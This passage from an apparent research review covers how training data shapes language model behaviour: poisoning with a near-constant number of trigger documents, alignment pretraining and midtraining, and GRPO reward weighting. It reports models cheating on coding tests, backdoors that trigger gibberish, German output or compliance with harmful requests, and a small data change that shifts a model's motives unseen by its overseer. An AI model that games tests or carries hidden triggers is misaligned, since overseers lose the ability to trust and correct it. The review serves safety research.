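The effect of training also depends on how often the model already cheats. Training on the same 146 answers without the instruction raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't believe it explains why leading models cheat. They agree that training on the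 code without the reasoning would be a useful further test.

### When the count matters more than the share

Very rare data can have a large effect if no other data concern the same behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger from 250 documents, but not from 100. The 250 documents' share of the training text hardly affected the result, though it fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

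Smaller experiments had similar results. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the amount of clean data again made little difference.

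An agent with a table and a constant step size would behave in much the same way. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't change the trigger's entry. With a step size of 0.01, 100 updates to that entry close 63% of the gap to its target, and 250 close 92%, however many updates to other entries come in between. The proportion of each kind of data matters when the data conflict, as in the earlier example of one parameter with targets 0 and 1.

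The comparison with a table is only approximate. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger, which would not happen if the trigger had its own entry. The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch (the examples used for one update) contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates that include poisoned data is what counts.

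A small remaining share can therefore falsely reassure an overseer who filters data. If a corpus contains 25,000 documents with the same trigger and the filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to steer a model by adding data. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so when similar texts continue in different ways, a model's output should reflect how often each continuation occurs. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports this pattern. It compared models trained on the same total amount of misaligned text, which made up either a constant 40% of the training data or a share that rose steadily from 5% to 80%. The share of misaligned text that the models generated stayed near 40% under the constant schedule and rose under the rising one. Fine-tuning on aligned text then seemed similarly effective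 for both models on the surface, but the rising schedule had produced internal representations that fine-tuning aligned more selectively.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. Each test question offered the model an aligned and a misaligned action.

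| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. The advantage persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. However, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so more bad examples in pretraining don't necessarily make the finished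 assistant behave worse.

Adding good examples late in training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they spread about ten times as much of this text over the whole of training. They tested only short questions with two possible answers, trained each version once and didn't use reinforcement learning.

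OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Tice and colleagues' findings. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens (word fragments) of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, documents with good examples still led to better choices than documents with bad ones, though the difference was smaller. In more varied chat tests, the two kinds of documents mostly gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents at all. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat, average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents in these chat and agent tests.

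OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents about either kind of AI may make failures of alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. They also say that 340 million tokens may be too few and that other kinds of documents might work better. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* objects more generally that pretraining has only a minor influence on alignment compared with post-training. Its example is Claude 4, which behaves mostly like the assistant its developers trained it to be and not like the AI systems of science fiction. This shows that post-training can outweigh pretraining in ordinary use, but not what happens in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

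Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied models that choose crews for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They midtrained their largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In the reverse experiment, with a profit-seeking model and 2% charter examples, profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46%.

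The 164 conflicting examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining because they are the only fine-tuning examples that distinguish between the two motives. The other 98% fit both equally well, and midtraining affects only where the model starts. The overseer would not have noticed the change by talking to the model, because it went on describing and endorsing the charter about as much as before.

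Midtraining also did little for rules that fine-tuning left out. Baines and colleagues included all seven rules of the charter in midtraining but only five in fine-tuning. The largest model then followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter midtraining. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

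### Which prompts count in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn much more from some prompts than from others even when the developer presents them all equally often. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt $G$ times and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

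Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the correct and the wrong answers more likely. With eight answers, the factor $\sigma$ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct answer and zero if all answers are right or all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which changes the factor to $\sigma^2$, or 0.25 and 0.11 in the first two cases. The division therefore shifts learning towards very easy and very hard prompts.

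Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a prompt. For large groups, the expected update is the average over prompts of $w(p)$ times the gradient of $p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare the weights $w(p)$ that different methods imply, and each weight corresponds to a different objective:

| Method | $w(p)$ | Weight at 5% success | At 50% | At 95% | Average it maximises |
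|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no division (Dr. GRPO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $p$ |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | $\ln p$ |

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, also derive the arcsine objective and point out that it always rises with $p$. GRPO still rewards success on every prompt, but an extra percentage point of success raises the objective more on some prompts than on others. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) mainly criticizes the large weight on easy prompts, which wastes effort on problems the model already solves reliably, and proposes a weighting that avoids this.

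The skew is milder with the small groups that developers use. Bay and Yearick's formulas imply that at a group size of eight, a prompt with 5% success has a weight of about 2.5 and one with 50% success has a weight of about 1.9. The small group size reduces the weight of hard prompts because all eight answers are usually wrong, which leaves nothing to compare.

These silent groups are common. Using one model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would be silent at a group size of eight and 17% at 64. Another method, DAPO, discards silent groups and draws new ones, and its effect on the objective depends on which prompts the new groups come from. Silent groups contribute nothing, so replacing them with groups from other randomly chosen prompts speeds up learning on all prompts by the same factor and leaves their relative weights unchanged.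 But if the developer resamples the same prompt until a group contains both right and wrong answers, hard and easy prompts gain weight. A prompt with a 5% success rate produces a mixed group of eight only 34% of the time, so its weight roughly triples. The weight then grows like $1/p$ for very hard prompts, as in maximum likelihood, and like $1/(1-p)$ for very easy ones.

Neither method helps with a prompt that the model never solves. Showing the prompt ten times as often only produces ten times as many silent groups. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) likewise finds that uniform sampling can waste computation on easy questions, while the scarcity of correct answers limits learning on hard ones.

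The weights can change the final result only if the model can't solve all its prompts. If it can, all three objectives in the table have the same maximum. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with GRPO and 88% without the division. As with skewed updates in a table, the weights changed the speed of learning. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

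When prompts compete, the objective can decide the outcome. Suppose the model can't tell two kinds of prompt apart. Method A solves the first kind, which makes up 60% of the data, and method B solves the second. If the model uses A with probability $q$, its success rates are $q$ and $1-q$. Average success is highest at $q=1$, and so is the arcsine objective, because GRPO gives both kinds the same weight and the more common one wins. Maximum likelihood instead maximises

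$$0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q=0.6$. This model solves 52% of prompts on the first try instead of 60%, but in ten tries it solves nearly all of both kinds, while the other model never solves the second kind.

The overseer's control over the result also depends on the objective. Under the first two objectives, changing the mix from 60/40 to 51/49 does not affect the limit, but changing it to 49/51 makes the model switch entirely to method B. Under maximum likelihood, $q$ follows the share of the data.

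Tajwar and colleagues approximate maximum likelihood by dividing by the group's average reward, where GRPO divides by its standard deviation. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their method matched or beat GRPO on the first try in all four tests. With many tries per problem, it beat both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons, whereas GRPO often solved fewer problems than the original model. In other experiments, GRPO and a method without the division pushed success rates on individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while their method kept a broad range of success rates.

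The division by $\sigma$ can also change what training converges to when outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while GRPO without the division produced well-calibrated predictions.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time and the model loses the square of its prediction error. If its predictions are near $q$, the average push is proportional to

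$$0.6\,(1-q) - 0.4\,q = 0.6 - q,$$

which is zero at the correct probability. All predictions in a group face the same outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The average push becomes $0.6-0.4=0.2$ wherever the prediction stands, and the model moves towards certainty. The division has acted like outcome-dependent selection, because it gives one outcome more weight than its frequency justifies.

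### What separates the cases

The effect of changing the data seems to depend largely on what the model learned about the same behaviour from the rest of its training, although the experiments used different models and measures.

| Change to the data | Effect on the model | Other training that affected the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| risky financial advice removed | misaligned answers disappeared | harmless chats didn't teach misalignment |
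| refusal examples removed | refusals fell | coding examples didn't teach refusal |
| 250 trigger documents added | the trigger worked | clean text didn't contain the trigger |
| 2% conflicting crew choices added | the preference shifted sharply | the other 98% fitted both motives |
| examples of both-sides answers removed | no more effect than random deletion | coding examples also brought out the habit |
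| dishonest code removed | cheating rose in some models | kept answers still discussed how to pass the tests |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | no average difference in agent tests | later reinforcement learning had a larger effect |

Before building a filter, an overseer can test whether training on unrelated data, such as coding problems, also produces the habit. If it does, deleting the obvious examples is unlikely to remove the habit. The test isn't conclusive, since coding problems only weakly taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering still failed.

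The pattern is also mostly an interpretation after the fact. Baines and colleagues come closest to testing it. They held the model, the midtraining and the number of fine-tuning examples constant, and changed only whether 2% of the examples contradicted the motive from midtraining.
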